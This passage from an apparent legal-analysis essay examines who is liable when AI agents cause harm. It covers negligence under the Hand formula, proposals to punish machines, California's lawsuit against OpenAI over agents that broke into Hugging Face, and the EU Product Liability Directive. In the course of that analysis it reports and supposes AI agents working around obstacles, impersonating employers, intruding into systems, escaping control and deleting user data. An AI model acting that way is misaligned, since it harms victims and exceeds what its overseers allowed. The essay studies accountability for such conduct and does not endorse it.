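B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the builder of the open version leaves out an authorization gate for new kinds of action. Reviewing 20 new actions would take someone 100 minutes, which costs $50 at $30 an hour. If there is a 5 percent chance that the model will impersonate an employer and cause a $4,000 loss, the expected loss is $200. Leaving out the gate is then negligent, assuming the gate would reliably prevent the impersonation. If the chance were 1 percent, the expected loss would be only $40, and the builder would not be negligent under the formula.

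The calculation requires a value for P but no claim about what the model wanted. Disturbance tests and earlier incidents are some of the best evidence for P. A builder who had seen the open version work around a web form should expect it to work around other obstacles, including some that are there for good reasons.

Ayres and Balkin's proposal uses an objective standard, so it would work just as well if they were wrong that AI systems lack intentions. A critic could say they are too sure of this, since philosophers disagree about what beliefs and desires require. A more serious weakness is that the proposal treats deliberate and careless harm alike. Criminal law rightly separates them, and a fraudster should not get the same treatment as a builder who set a limit too high.

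### Punishing the machine

Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch take the other possibility seriously in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They consider cases where an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no person is guilty of a crime. The open version's impersonation could be one of these cases.

Abbott and Sarch argue that a machine's lack of a guilty mind does not rule out punishing it, because the law already punishes companies, usually by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company, and some offences need no guilty mind. They also suggest that a machine could meet a functional test of intention based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work. Under this test, someone who intends a result watches for ways to make it more likely and adjusts what they do. This is very close to a disturbance test. The open version, which won back 42 of 54 lost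 replies by adjusting, would probably count as intending to get replies. If it posed as employers to get more of them, it would also have intended the deception, as a means.

Abbott and Sarch see some possible benefits in punishing machines. Shutting down a harmful system could deter the people who make and own such systems, because they would lose money, and a conviction could express society's condemnation to the victims. But Abbott and Sarch conclude that the drawbacks are too great. Convicting a machine might require giving it some form of legal personality, which could lead to claims that it has rights. A conviction might also let the people behind the machine avoid blame. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability.

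The mailing pipeline gives another reason to agree with Abbott and Sarch. An operator can start an identical copy of a punished pipeline within minutes, so deleting the original would deter nobody. Withdrawing the model would hurt the provider, but also every honest customer. Abbott and Sarch are closer to Ayres and Balkin than their title suggests, since both pairs would seek payment from people and companies. They differ over whether the machine's state of mind could ever matter, which Abbott and Sarch leave open for a future case in which the benefits are greater.

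### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July intrusion at Hugging Face and other incidents. OpenAI had provided the models, built the test and run the agents, so there is no need to divide responsibility among a provider, a builder and an operator. The dispute is mainly about what the company knew, how it responded and what it told the public.

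The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI removes or leaves out safeguards while it experiments, that it missed or ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack, and that it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. The state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. In *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wells (2026) quotes Attorney General Bonta rejecting the idea "that we can pass off the blame to machines".

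The state makes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safety measures. That law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, an old idea that covers interference with rights a whole community shares, as when someone blocks a road or fouls a river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices put the public, institutions and critical infrastructure at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

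The nuisance claim is more uncertain. An attack on one company, Hugging Face, doesn't obviously interfere with a right that everybody shares. The California Department of Justice tries to address this by citing similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases, and by arguing that a future loss of control could threaten anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

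Public nuisance claims over dangerous products have some precedent. In 2017, a California appeal court upheld a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, but the court required proof that they knew of the danger at the time. That requirement may be why the complaint stresses OpenAI's knowledge so heavily.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California wants court orders that make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also wants the company to return improperly obtained money or property, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

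If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. They could be far higher if the court counted a violation for each person who saw a misleading statement, as California courts have done in some earlier cases. Even so, the orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, because they could change how it tests its models.

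OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general's office, but the state alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

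Pusateri's point about other labs could help or hurt OpenAI. If every lab has this problem, singling out OpenAI may be unfair, but it is also harder to argue that OpenAI couldn't have foreseen it.

The case has hardly begun, and there were no reports of a ruling by early December 2026. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026), a commentary that supports the suit, quotes the state's argument that its laws against harming and deceiving the public are not new, even if the technology is. The court will have to decide how well those laws fit the technology.

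A judge could decide both claims without settling whether the agents had goals, or whether they were agents in any philosophical sense. Their behaviour still matters as evidence. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to complete their tasks. If so, the models' persistence is a reason to say that the company should have expected trouble. The state also alleges that the models don't behave predictably. This is consistent with its claim that the attack was foreseeable if OpenAI could foresee the kind of attack without knowing when it would come or whom it would hit.

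### A suit that depends on knowledge

A separate suit over the same intrusion comes closer to the issue in the Morris case. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone or something to access it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

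The group also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the simplest version of the responsibility gap in court.

But it doesn't prove that OpenAI did anything knowingly. A defendant can still dispute whether it caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and the nonprofit still has to prove that OpenAI had the knowledge the computer crime law requires. Morris knew that his worm would enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI apparently learned of the break-in afterwards, so the nonprofit may have to persuade the court that knowingly running dangerous agents is enough. The state seems to have an easier argument, because it can win by showing that OpenAI knew of the danger, even if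 the company didn't know of the attack.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, liability hardly depends on what the defendant knew. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

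An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but they don't have to show that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the court can presume either one if the injured person has shown that it is likely.

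Suppose a company sells the open version as an assistant for home users, and the assistant deletes a customer's family photographs while tidying an inbox. The company that built the assistant would be liable as its manufacturer if a defect caused the deletion. If the defect was in the language model, the model's provider could also be liable, as the maker of a component. The directive places no duty on the customer, who is the operator because she set the assistant running.

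The directive still generally excuses a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states can limit this defence. Matthias's responsibility gap could therefore reappear for an entirely new kind of failure. The defence would get weaker once other companies had published reports of similar failures.

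The directive also lets only individuals claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. They can claim only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Someone who only lost money to a fraudulent mailing pipeline would have to use other laws, whichever version of the pipeline sent the mail.
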